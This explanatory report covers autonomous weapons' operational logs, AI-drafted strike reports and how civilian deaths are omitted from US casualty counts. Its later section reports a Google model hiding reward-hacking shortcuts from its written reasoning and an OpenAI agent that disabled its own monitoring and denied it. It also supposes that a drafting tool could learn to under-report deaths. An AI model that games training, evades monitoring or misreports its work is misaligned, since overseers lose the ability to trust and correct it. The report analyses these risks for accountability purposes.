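# Operational logs of autonomous military systems and the omission of civilian casualties from official reports

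## From a strike to an official casualty count

A military strike that involves a computer usually produces two accounts. The first is the operational log, a time-stamped record that machines make as events happen. It covers what a system sensed, how it classified what it sensed, which commands it received and what it did. The second is the official report, which here means any account a military gives to superiors, the legislature or the public, from a unit's write-up of one mission to an annual casualty figure. People write the report afterwards, sometimes years later, and it can omit civilians who died in the strike.

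Armed forces increasingly use software to find targets, so the only record of much of what happened in an attack may be data that the attacking force holds. Whether that data could prevent civilian deaths from being left out of the official count depends on how that count is compiled.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature. The weapon compares the reading with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The definition includes weapons without artificial intelligence, such as landmines.

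A more elaborate example is Phalanx, a US Navy gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes it as an "out-of-the-loop" system, meaning that a sailor can watch it and switch it off but cannot keep up with it. The limits of this category are still disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed definition a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. In November 2026, a UN conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on such weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to US and Russian opposition.

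A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who then decide. The main US example is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It draws on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose algorithms pick out objects in satellite images, video and radar.

The person who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. After a drone strike with a human crew, investigators can question the people who watched the screen. After an autonomous strike, they may have only the log, which may be sparse. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an alleged test in mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar. A Ukrainian drone developer made the claim, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.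 Whether or not the test happened, any weapon that works with little or no data link may leave few operator logs and little video, as the article notes.

So far, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. But US forces have used decision-support systems in large air campaigns over inhabited areas, and in those campaigns it is already possible to trace a civilian death from the strike to the published count.

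### One death in Al Qaim

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. His brother identified the remains that emergency workers found. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, matched him to the one death from that night that the US military later acknowledged.

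The chain begins with video, images and radar returns from sensors. Instruments record this data automatically, but someone chose where to point them and for how long. In this case, airborne sensors "observed the strike clearly in favorable weather conditions", according to a short entry on the strike in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025).

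The next record is the operational log, which the system writes. Its designers and buyers decide beforehand which events it will store, so anything they leave out will be missing from every later account. The US military has published no log of this strike, and its statements show how little it can or will reconstruct. That February the chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find the targets. Two years later a CENTCOM spokesperson first told Airwars that there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting of the strike that killed al-Rawi, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was among the 85 the officer had described. AI's part in his death therefore remains in dispute. A log that linked each target to the software that proposed it would have settled the matter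 if someone had checked it.

The unit that carried out the strike writes the after-action report, which adds human wording to the record. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction to all US commands that took effect six weeks before the strike, requires every unit to pass on "as soon as practicable" information that civilians may have been hurt. A crew can report a man beside the car only if it noticed him, and it chooses how to describe him.

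The command, or a subordinate force it tasks, then assesses the damage as part of what the instruction calls combat assessment. The main purpose is to find out whether the weapon had its intended effect. An analyst can establish from one image that a car burned out without learning whether anyone was standing next to it. Analysts must report any signs of civilian casualties they come across.

The civilian-harm assessment is the first step that focuses on civilian casualties. A specialised staff, the civilian harm assessment cell, collects reports from inside the military and from relatives, journalists and aid groups. In an initial review, it tries to match each report to a known US operation. If the reviewers find no match, they may recommend dropping the case. In 2024 US Africa Command reviewed seven reports of civilian harm and closed five, four of them because it could not connect the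 report to any use of weapons. Poor records of where and when US forces fired can therefore end a case at the initial review.

Cases that are not screened out go to a full assessment, which asks whether it is "more likely than not" that US operations harmed civilians. The assessors must be people who did not take part in the strike, but they need not visit the site or speak to anyone. In the Al Qaim case, they had intelligence reports, imagery, open sources and information from the Iraqi foreign ministry, but no witness interviews and no site visit "by the involved unit", a phrase that leaves it unclear which unit did the assessment.

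A commander, or someone the commander designates, can then approve the assessment as the command's finding, send it back with guidance, order a different command to redo it, or open an investigation. The same level of command decides what goes into the quarterly public reports that the instruction requires. In "exceptional cases" the head of a regional command may leave an incident out of these reports, for instance to protect information given in confidence or to counter disinformation.

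Approved findings go through the Joint Staff to the Pentagon's policy office, which prepares the Section 1057 report, the annual account to Congress of civilian casualties caused by US operations. The report for 2024 lists Al-Rawi as "one adult male", without naming him or mentioning AI, and includes him in a worldwide total of two civilians killed and two injured. Airwars notes that up to three civilians were reported dead after the February 2024 strikes, as well as up to five medical workers of an Iraqi paramilitary force. The Department produced its report in April 2025, fourteen months after the strikes. On the same timetable, the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, belongs in a report due in 2027. Senator Reed's office puts the dead in that strike at 175 or more in *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*.

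The middle steps of this process have since weakened. The Intercept (2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon abandoned its planned central database of civilian harm, and that in May 2026 CENTCOM's commander knew of only one active civilian-casualty investigation.

### Log and report, omission and concealment

Al-Rawi's case also shows why a log cannot simply replace a report. Sensors recorded the explosion clearly, but a brother had to identify the dead. A log can establish the time, place, weapon and command, but someone must determine later whether the dead were civilians, using information from outside the machine.

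How far a casualty report can be corrected depends on the records behind it. In 2025 Africa Command added a teenage boy to the acknowledged deaths from an airstrike seven years earlier near El Burr, Somalia. Civil society groups had supplied new information, and because the footage of the strike had been kept, assessors were able to re-examine it with new methods.

A civilian death missing from an official report is an omission whatever the cause, and concealment is intentional omission. People acting in good faith can omit deaths at every step between a strike and the official count, sometimes through clerical error. The latest *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), lists 68 killed and 47 injured in a strike near Saada, Yemen, in a table, but reverses those figures in the text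 below it. The official total of 153 dead for 2025 is correct only if the table is right; using the figures in the text, it would be 132. Even the higher total is well under the 208 deaths that the research project Costs of War gives for the Yemen campaign. The report's cover also has the same reference number and production date as the previous year's edition, which looks like an old file reused in a hurry, with no sign of intent to conceal.

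*UK special forces chiefs allegedly deleted war crimes data ahead of probe* (Arab News, 2023), which relays a story in The Times, reports an allegation that British special forces commanders destroyed computer data before military police could examine it for evidence of the killing of unarmed Afghans. If this is true, it is concealment. But readers of the official figures cannot tell whether deaths are missing because someone deleted a file or because someone compiled a table carelessly. Determining which happened requires evidence about what people knew and did.

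### The rules behind the word "civilian"

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, does not forbid every attack that kills civilians. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) sets out the rules that matter most. Under the rule of distinction, a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality bars an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Because the test depends on what the attacker expected when deciding to strike, the death toll alone cannot establish whether an attack was proportionate. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

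A civilian is, roughly, anyone who is not a member of the fighting forces. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motive. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base can lawfully be attacked during the theft if he means to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt.

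Who gets counted depends on these definitions. The annual US figure excludes civilians who, in the military's judgement, lost their protection by joining in the fighting. An official who classes a dead man as a fighter therefore removes him from the total without altering any records.

States also have a limited duty to investigate. They must repress grave breaches of the law and suppress other violations, but as an article in Just Security, an online law journal, points out, the law contains no rules on how they should do this. An investigator may draw on operational logs, footage or witnesses, but no treaty lists what evidence must be collected. The duty also covers only suspected violations, and not every civilian death is one. The Department of Defense says explicitly that civilian harm does not necessarily indicate a violation, and that it does not regard its own assessment procedures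 as required by treaty or customary law. Whether a death in a lawful strike is counted therefore depends on military policy and, in the United States, on the act of Congress that requires the annual report.

### Where the evidence comes from

There is no publicly known case of anyone altering an autonomous weapon's own log to hide civilian deaths. This is weak reassurance, because few of these weapons have been used near civilians and militaries seldom publish the logs, so a case could exist without outsiders knowing.

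The documented failures come from strikes that people carried out, in some cases with AI assistance. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) opens with three by US forces: the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 people, a 2019 air attack in Syria that killed dozens of women and children, and the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Journalists in Kabul quickly contradicted the government's account of who had died in the drone strike (The Intercept, 2021).

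Evidence from these cases applies fairly well to the later stages of reporting a death from an autonomous weapon, because assessment cells, commanders and those who write the annual reports would handle it much as they handled al-Rawi's. The evidence applies less well to the first stages, because in nearly all of these cases there was a crew to question.

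## What an operational log records and what it misses

Armed forces seldom publish their weapons' logs, so the best public evidence of what these logs could contain comes from civilian recorders, data formats for drones, and proposals by engineers and arms-control researchers.

### From flight recorders to audit trails

Most of these proposals are modelled on the flight recorder. Larger aircraft began carrying flight recorders in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early recorders stored the pilots' control movements and the position of the control surfaces. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings. Because the recorder stores both the pilot's actions and the aircraft's response, investigators can tell a pilot's mistake from a jammed rudder.

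Recorders have limited memory and overwrite their oldest data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder usually keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds because it is only needed for investigating crashes. For self-driving cars, investigators also need to know whether the person or the software was in control. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes proposed UN rules that provide for a data storage system in addition to the crash recorder.

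Researchers then applied the idea to machines that choose their own actions. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) used a theorem from computer science to argue that no program can always recognise the morally better of two actions. Because this makes some errors unavoidable, they wanted compulsory event logging for all AI systems, including weapons, with digital signatures to prevent later manipulation. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for a recorder that also stores the internal state of a robot's "ethical governor", a module that checks planned actions against rules. It acknowledged that research was still needed on what to record and how often.

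Winfield and colleagues later published a draft standard for robots that deal with the public. It requires every record to include the time and a checksum, a short number computed from the data to detect accidental corruption. A log that meets the standard could still give investigators little more than a list of times, because nearly everything else is optional, including camera frames, the commanded and actual positions of the motors, and the robot's decision with the reason for it.

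*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a "glass box" for weapons, so called because its hardware and software would be open to inspection. It was meant to prove, under a treaty banning autonomous weapons, that a human had ordered each attack. The state would keep the video that the operator saw, footage of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. A second box on the weapon would record when it fired. A shot fired before the console issued the command cannot have been caused by it. The scheme suits remotely controlled weapons. An autonomous weapon has no operator at the controls to film when it attacks, so far more of the record has to come from its software.

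*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), written for a US national security commission, recommended logging an AI system's classifications and actions, the internal states that led to them, and how operators used the system. It noted that standards for such audit trails did not yet exist.

Current work extends the record back to the time before a system goes into service. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) deals with the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what settings it had, who approved it and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many organisations this information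 is scattered across software tools and email threads, or nobody recorded it. The same would apply to a weapon, whose flight log can give a version number, but only records from before the launch can show who approved that version and based on which tests.

### What each field is for

Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) point out in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* that computer logs usually serve the developers and administrators who design them, and may be of little use for explaining why a system acted as it did. An investigator of a civilian death would want that explanation.

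| Field | Why an investigator wants it |
|---|---|
| Time | Puts events in order and allows comparison with radio traffic, satellite images and witnesses' accounts |
| Position and height | Ties the attack to a particular street or building, and so to a report of deaths there |
| Sensor frames | Let a person look at the object that the software classified |
| Software and model version | Lets engineers run the same program again on the same frames |
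| Target class and confidence score | Show which label the software assigned, and by what margin the score passed the threshold for attack |
| Alternatives rejected | Show whether "bus" came a close second, and which other objects the weapon passed over |
| Geographic limits | Show where the commander permitted attacks and whether the weapon stayed inside |
| Rules loaded | Show which thresholds, abort conditions and list of protected sites applied on this flight |
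| Operator commands | Show what people ordered, when, and which orders reached the weapon |
| Weapon release | Fixes the moment of attack |
| Loss of link | Marks the period in which nobody could have stopped the weapon |

Existing military formats have room for much of this. ST 0601, a standard for the data that accompanies drone video, has fields for the weapons on board, the weapon fired and the operational mode, according to documentation from ImpleoTV, a video software company. A companion standard for detected targets has fields for an object's class and location, the tracking algorithm and the confidence level, as listed in ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*. But ImpleoTV's *UAS LDS Packet example* lists only two compulsory items in each packet of drone data, a time stamp and a checksum, and permits any combination of the others, so a drone can follow the format without ever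 reporting that it fired.

Even time is hard to record accurately, because clocks drift. If the weapon's clock runs two seconds slow, a shot can appear to come before the command that caused it. In the draft standard from Winfield and colleagues, the log therefore includes both the robot's own time and the recorder's.

In an example from Kacianka and colleagues, a small drone strays left into restricted airspace, and investigators can use its command log to help work out why. If the log contains a stream of "go left" commands, the pilot steered it there. If it contains one such command and nothing after it, the drone should have stopped and hovered, so investigators should look for a fault. The sample log also gives the pilot's reasons for flying, but Kacianka and colleagues had to add those by hand, since no technical system can record an intention.

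The 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, by a crewed US gunship shows why a log should record which rules an autonomous weapon has loaded. According to Drake (2021), in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the gunship took off early, without the no-strike list that identified protected buildings, and its only data link failed. The coordinates it had for a Taliban compound led to an empty field, so the crew searched by eye and settled on a similar-looking building, which was the hospital. Senior officers confirmed the new coordinates without checking their own no-strike list. An autonomous weapon would store that list as a file. Unless the log records whether the software loaded the file, and which edition, it may be impossible to find out afterwards.

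### A hypothetical attack, from launch to impact

The following example is invented, including all the numbers. A force launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, to find a mobile rocket launcher near a town. The commander permits attacks inside a box of four by three kilometres. The software may attack an object only if its score for "rocket launcher" is at least 0.90 and the software detects no person within 50 metres. These are a few of the thousands of entries the munition writes:

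| Time (UTC) | Event | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00.0 | Launch | Software 4.2; image model 17; rule set 9; no-strike list of 1 June; box B3 |
| 14:03:12.4 | Command received | Operator 0417: enable autonomous attack |
| 14:11:40.1 | Object 12 rejected | Lorry 0.81; rocket launcher 0.13; bus 0.06 |
| 14:19:05.7 | Link lost | Last command received 14:03:12.4 |
| 14:29:31.2 | Object 31 detected | Rocket launcher 0.93; lorry 0.05; bus 0.02; inside box B3; frame 44,280 |
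| 14:29:33.0 | Rule check passed | Score above 0.90; persons detected within 50 m: 0; no match on no-strike list |
| 14:29:46.5 | Dive begins | Warhead armed |
| 14:29:54.8 | Object 31 reclassified | Lorry 0.58; rocket launcher 0.39; bus 0.03; height 60 m, too low to abort |
| 14:29:55.9 | Last entry | Height 3 m |

Object 31 was a flatbed lorry carrying steel pipes, parked against the wall of a house. An investigator with the whole log could establish that an identifiable operator enabled autonomous attack at 14:03, and that nobody could have called the munition off in the almost eleven minutes before impact. The investigator could also establish that the munition stayed inside its assigned area and followed its rules, and that about a second before impact, with a closer view, the software changed the object's label from launcher to lorry.

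The control station's copy, however, stops at 14:19:05, when the link failed. It records the operator's authorisation and one lorry that the software correctly left alone, but nothing about the attack. The later entries, which included the strongest evidence that the attack was a mistake, existed only on the munition and were lost when it exploded.

### Storage, radio links and the warhead

A cheap memory card can hold thirty minutes of both video and event entries, so memory is not the main obstacle. Video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 1.1 gigabytes in that time. Ten one-kilobyte event entries per second take up 18 megabytes, roughly a sixtieth as much.

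The difference matters when the munition has to send the data by radio. Suppose the link carries 100 kilobits per second. The event entries need 80, so the munition can send each one as it writes it. Video of the same half-hour would take 25 hours to send. Better links exist, and in a 2008 exercise the US research organisation MITRE sent a drone's video and the accompanying data together over a military link. But terrain and enemy jamming weaken links, and transmitting gives away a drone's presence. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that these weapons are attractive partly because they can, in theory, keep operating where the signal is lost.

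A drone that returns from its mission can bring its log back. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (Aljohani, Mukkamalai and Olariu, 2024) proposes a strike drone with a tamper-proof black box. The drone transmits little during the mission, and operators retrieve its data when it returns. A loitering munition does not return, and its memory sits next to a warhead, so the explosion can destroy the log. Engineers could put the memory in a hardened case like that of a flight recorder, which would add weight, but someone would then have to find it, possibly in enemy territory.

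The alternative is to send the record before the attack. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) calls for a weapon that destroys itself to transmit its pre-attack data to the control station immediately, but adds that the rules for such weapons still need work. The proposal concerns remotely operated weapons, which cannot attack without a link. For an autonomous munition, the most a designer can do is have it send the important items first. Twenty entries and one compressed picture of 100 kilobytes would take about ten seconds on the weak link above. In the hypothetical, 23 seconds passed between the rule check and the impact, which would have been enough time if there had been any link. Without one, the control station can at least log when it lost contact, so that investigators know which part of the flight is missing.

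Kacianka and colleagues warn that very detailed logging may also slow the system down. But if a designer keeps only the small event log, there will be no pictures of the lorry for a person to look at.

### What onboard sensors cannot record

A weapon's log records data about the weapon, but the people it kills are outside the weapon, unlike the passengers a flight recorder may help account for, who are in the aircraft with it. The log also stops just as the harm begins if the weapon destroys itself.

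In the hypothetical, five people were inside the house beside the lorry. Two died at once and a third died in hospital nine days later. None of the five appears in the log, because the roof blocks an ordinary camera's view and a thermal camera mostly measures the roof's temperature. The entry "persons detected: 0" is correct because it records only the detector's output. If an officer copies it into the after-action report as "no civilians present", the official account omits the three deaths even though the log is intact.

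The strike drone that Aljohani and colleagues describe would abort its mission if civilians were close to the target. They consider night missions safer because civilians, especially children, are very unlikely to be around then. That may be true of a street or an open field, but in a town most people are indoors at night, where the drone's cameras cannot find them. The attack on the Kunduz hospital began at 2:08 a.m. According to Drake, the gunship fired for 29 minutes at a building with patients and staff inside, although it had a human crew that could have held fire.

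Even when the sensors do detect someone, the label "person" does not include a name, age or occupation, so others have to identify the dead, as they did in Al Qaim. Stored information about a place can also be wrong. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, cites a school that had been in civilian use for over a decade, which the information available to the targeting algorithm did not show. A log of such an attack might list the target as a "military compound" even if the logging system worked correctly.

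Designers can log only events that they anticipate and that the machine can detect. Kacianka and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner left unattended in a room with a vase, which its owner later finds broken. The robot normally reaches a wall after 30 seconds, but the log has a bump after 15, so it hit something in the middle of the room. It may have hit the vase, or a cat that then knocked the vase over. Kacianka and colleagues suggest combining a machine's log with outside observation, which is more likely to capture what nobody expected. After an airstrike, that would mean footage from another aircraft, hospital records and neighbours' accounts.

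### Why inputs and outputs do not explain a neural network

The hypothetical log fully explains why the attack passed the rule check. The score was above 0.90, the system detected no person nearby, and the site was not on the no-strike list. Programmers wrote those rules, so the software can record exactly which conditions it tested and the result of each test. The mistake was in the score of 0.93, which the system produced one step earlier, and the log does not show why it produced that number.

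An image-recognition network combines the brightness values of an image's pixels with millions of stored numbers, layer after layer, to calculate a score for each class. Training adjusts the stored numbers until the scores fit the labels on a large set of pictures. No programmer writes a rule such as "launchers have tubes". People call such systems black boxes because, as Just Security notes, users can know what went in and what came out, but not necessarily how the system got from one to the other.

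More detailed logging would not solve this problem. Engineers who have the original frame and the exact version of the model can repeat the calculation and save every intermediate number, but few of those numbers correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as a tube or a shadow. Horvitz and colleagues recommend logging the internal states that were important for a decision, but working out which ones those are in a neural network is a research question.

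Engineers can still test whether the pipes influenced the network by painting them out of frame 44,280 and running the model again. If the score for "rocket launcher" falls from 0.93 to 0.20, the pipes contributed to that score. This is useful evidence about one picture, but it does not show how the network will classify the next lorry. The test also requires the frame, preferably as the network received it, because video compression discards detail. The small event log is the record most likely to reach the control station, but it cannot support this test on its own.

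The score can also mislead an investigator. Many classifiers divide a total of 1.0 among the classes they have, and the one in the example has no class for a lorry loaded with pipes, so it has to divide the score among launcher, lorry and bus, however poorly they fit. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. In such conditions, a score of 0.93 need not mean a 93 per cent chance of being right, and an investigator who reads it that way will think the attack better founded than it was. A designer could have a language model add a written explanation to each entry, but the explanation would also be a generated output and might not match the calculation behind the score.

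## When an AI system writes or summarises its own record

Few commanders will read thousands of log entries, so they need summaries. Armed forces can now use a language model, an AI that reads and writes text, to produce them. The model may be part of the system whose actions it describes.

### Log, agent memory and explanation

People use the word "memory" for several kinds of record that differ in their value as evidence. One kind is the append-only log, an operational log in which software can add entries but cannot change or delete earlier ones. Ojewale and colleagues contrast this kind of record with the documents that organisations usually publish about their AI systems, which people compile by hand and which describe a system at one moment. In the hypothetical attack described earlier, the munition classified object 31 as a rocket launcher and, 23 seconds later, as a lorry, and an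 append-only log would keep both labels.

Agent memory is information that an AI system stores for its own later use and may rewrite or condense. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task fills that space, the surrounding software often has the model summarise what has happened so far, then continues from the summary instead of the original text. The summary is meant to keep what the next step requires. A system that tracks vehicles might keep "object 12: lorry, ignore" and drop the picture and the score of 0.81. If it later reclassifies the object, it may overwrite the note, leaving no trace of the earlier label in its memory.

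A system can also write an explanation or summary for people, such as a draft after-action report or an answer to an officer who asks why it recommended a target. The model writes this text from whatever it has at that point, which may be the full log, its own condensed memory or little more than the question.

Of the log, the agent memory and the system's written explanation, the log is the best evidence of what the system detected, which commands it received and what it did, provided that separate software writes it and the AI system cannot alter it. Agent memory can establish what information the system had when it took its next step. If a warning about a school was lost when the system condensed its memory, that could explain why a later recommendation ignored the school. But investigators can find this out only if the log stores a copy of the memory at each rewrite. A written explanation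 proves that the system produced those words at that time, and so shows what an officer may have relied on. Investigators have to check its claims about the attack itself against the log.

### How a summary omits a death

Suppose that a surveillance drone reaches the site of the hypothetical attack eight minutes after the munition hit the lorry. Of the five people in the house, a man and a girl are dead, and a woman has injuries that will kill her nine days later. The drone's log, also invented, includes these entries:

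| Entry | Time (UTC) | Event | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 14:38:10 | Vehicle assessed | Object 31 destroyed 0.97 |
| 102 | 14:38:44 | Building assessed | Wall beside object 31 collapsed 0.93 |
| 103 | 14:39:20 | Person detected | Inside building; motionless 0.91; adult male 0.84; weapon 0.03; label: military-age male |
| 104 | 14:47:02 | Group detected | Four people carry an object out of the building; human body 0.62 |
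| 105 | 14:55:31 | Vehicle detected | Ambulance 0.86 |
| 106 | 14:58:09 | Person detected | On stretcher, entering ambulance 0.74 |

An AI system drafts a report from this log. Its settings prescribe a fixed template, ignore anything with a score below 0.80 and allow at most 20 words:

> Target vehicle destroyed. Adjoining building damaged. One military-age male killed. Civilian casualties: none identified. No further strike is needed.

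With different settings, the same system has to mention every entry about a person, cite its sources and leave legal status open:

> The strike destroyed the vehicle (101) and brought down a wall of the adjoining building (102). A man lay motionless inside, with no weapon detected (103). Four people carried out what may have been a body, possibly his (104, score 0.62). An ambulance arrived (105) and probably took someone away on a stretcher (106, score 0.74). The log does not establish whether these people were civilians, or whether anyone else was inside.

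In the first report, the line on civilians holds a template default, though nobody designed the report to hide anything. The drone's software has no "civilian" class, because that is a legal status that a camera cannot detect. The system therefore has nothing to enter on that line and will fill in the default after every strike until a person supplies the information.

The confidence cut-off removed entries 104 and 106, which concern the girl and the woman. Cut-offs help keep false alarms out of a report, but they bias a casualty count downwards. If 100 entries each had a score of 0.62, like number 104, and the scores were accurate, about 62 would be real bodies, and a report with a cut-off of 0.80 would include none of them. The cut-off is also stricter than the Pentagon's "more likely than not" test for acknowledging harm, which requires a probability of just over 50 per cent. Assessors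 who saw only the first report would not learn of evidence that might have met their standard.

The ambulance scored 0.86 and passed the cut-off, but the template's five lines had already used 19 of the 20 words, so the summary left it out. An ambulance does not prove that anyone died, but a mention of it would have given an assessor a reason to contact the local hospital, where the woman later died.

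The man's death is in the report, but under a label that could remove him from the civilian count. "Military-age male" is a US military term for a man or older boy who looks old enough to fight, whether or not he is a fighter. In the log, the label appears beside a weapon score of 0.03. The summary keeps the label, omits the score and changes "motionless" to "killed". A clerk who adds up the week's reports might enter him as one enemy killed, since the line for civilians reads "none identified". Anyone who summarises the clerk's table could not tell that the classification began as a computer's estimate of a man's age and sex.

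The civilian count therefore omits all three deaths, although the log has an entry relevant to each. The first report would probably not lead to a civilian-harm assessment unless a relative or an outside group came forward. The second report does not give the right number, and a reader cannot tell from it whether entries 103 and 104 concern one body or two. But the reader does know which frames to check and that there is an ambulance to trace.

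Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical clinic where an AI assistant drafts the notes of doctors' appointments. Months after the clinic starts using it, staff notice that patients with abnormal test results are getting follow-up care late. The assistant may have omitted some recommendations, or the doctors may have relied too much on its standard plans. To find the cause, the clinic needs records of which template produced each note and how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged. A military that uses AI to draft strike reports would need the same kind of records, including the cut-off and word limit that applied on the day.

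### When a model's account differs from its conduct

In the example, the draft omits deaths because of settings that anyone can inspect. A language model's account of its own actions can also be wrong because of how its developers trained it.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good grade without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests but does not work otherwise. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

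*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who monitored the model only through its written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible in this way, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any model it released. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful for finding them, although it was no longer a reliable way to count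 them.

Cheng also points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it did not yet exist. A military that bought a drafting tool could likewise misjudge how far to trust the tool's explanations.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

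Neither OpenAI's agent nor Google's model was a military system. The image classifier in a loitering munition usually writes no reasoning, so these findings apply mainly to language models that advise staff officers or draft their reports. The Google result suggests a risk for these models. If a developer trains a drafting tool to produce reports that officers accept without changes, and officers more often send back drafts that mention possible civilian deaths, the tool could learn to mention fewer deaths, even if nobody wanted that. No published study has tested this on military reports, but the risk is a good reason to grade a drafting tool against the log and never on how well its reports please their readers.

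### The US military's assistant for civilian assessments

The US military has already built an AI tool for a related task. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes the tool, citing the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The Center, which lost most of its staff in 2025, developed a prototype assistant by adding data on civilian harm to AskSage, the Army's general AI platform. The assistant helps staff analyse the civilian environment during operations, meaning broadly where people live and what they depend on. In an Army training exercise, it cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent, and several more units have asked for access.

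The assistant's assessments describe the people and places that an operation might affect, whereas civilian-harm assessments follow a strike. The Intercept does not report that anyone has used the assistant to count the dead, but its output could still affect a later count. If it omits a clinic, planners may not know to avoid the building, and an analyst who relies on the same data after a strike may not know that patients were inside.

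The figure of 97 per cent covers only time. A task that used to take ten hours would take 18 minutes, but the assessment could be worse. To find out, the Army would have to give the same area to the assistant and to experienced analysts, then compare both results with a checked list of the area's homes, schools and hospitals. The number of sites each missed would matter most. An exercise is also a limited test, because in a real operation the data may be old or missing, and people may have fled their homes since it was collected.

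The result leaves plenty of time for checking. Even if an officer spent an hour comparing the 18-minute draft with its sources, the task would take 87 per cent less time than before. Whether staff would use the time to check drafts or to produce more assessments depends on their commanders.

The Center has also used the spread of the Maven Smart System through the military to advance a tool that gives field commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment. A current defence official told The Intercept that the tool provided a "better layer of protection" for civilians. That is encouraging, but it is one official's judgement rather than a measured effect.

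### Checking a draft against the log

The argument for AI drafting is strongest when there are more strikes and claims than people can process. The US campaign against Iran used 13,629 munitions by May 2026, and Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm there. If Airwars submitted 300 of them, checking the time and place of each against every weapon release would take about four million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds. A language model could first extract the time and place from a witness's account in Persian. Analysts would then be less likely to dismiss a claim because they had searched the wrong day or misspelled a village. The search might also help with cases like the four that Africa Command closed in 2024 because it found no match.

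This works only if the command has the logs and accepts the claims. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which covers Latin America, and learned that the command had no mechanism for handling it.

AI drafting can also make reports more consistent. Two tired officers may describe the same motionless man differently, whereas software can apply one set of rules to every strike. But the software also repeats its mistakes. If a hundred officers each wrote their own report, some would probably mention the ambulance, but perhaps none would if they all used the template from the example.

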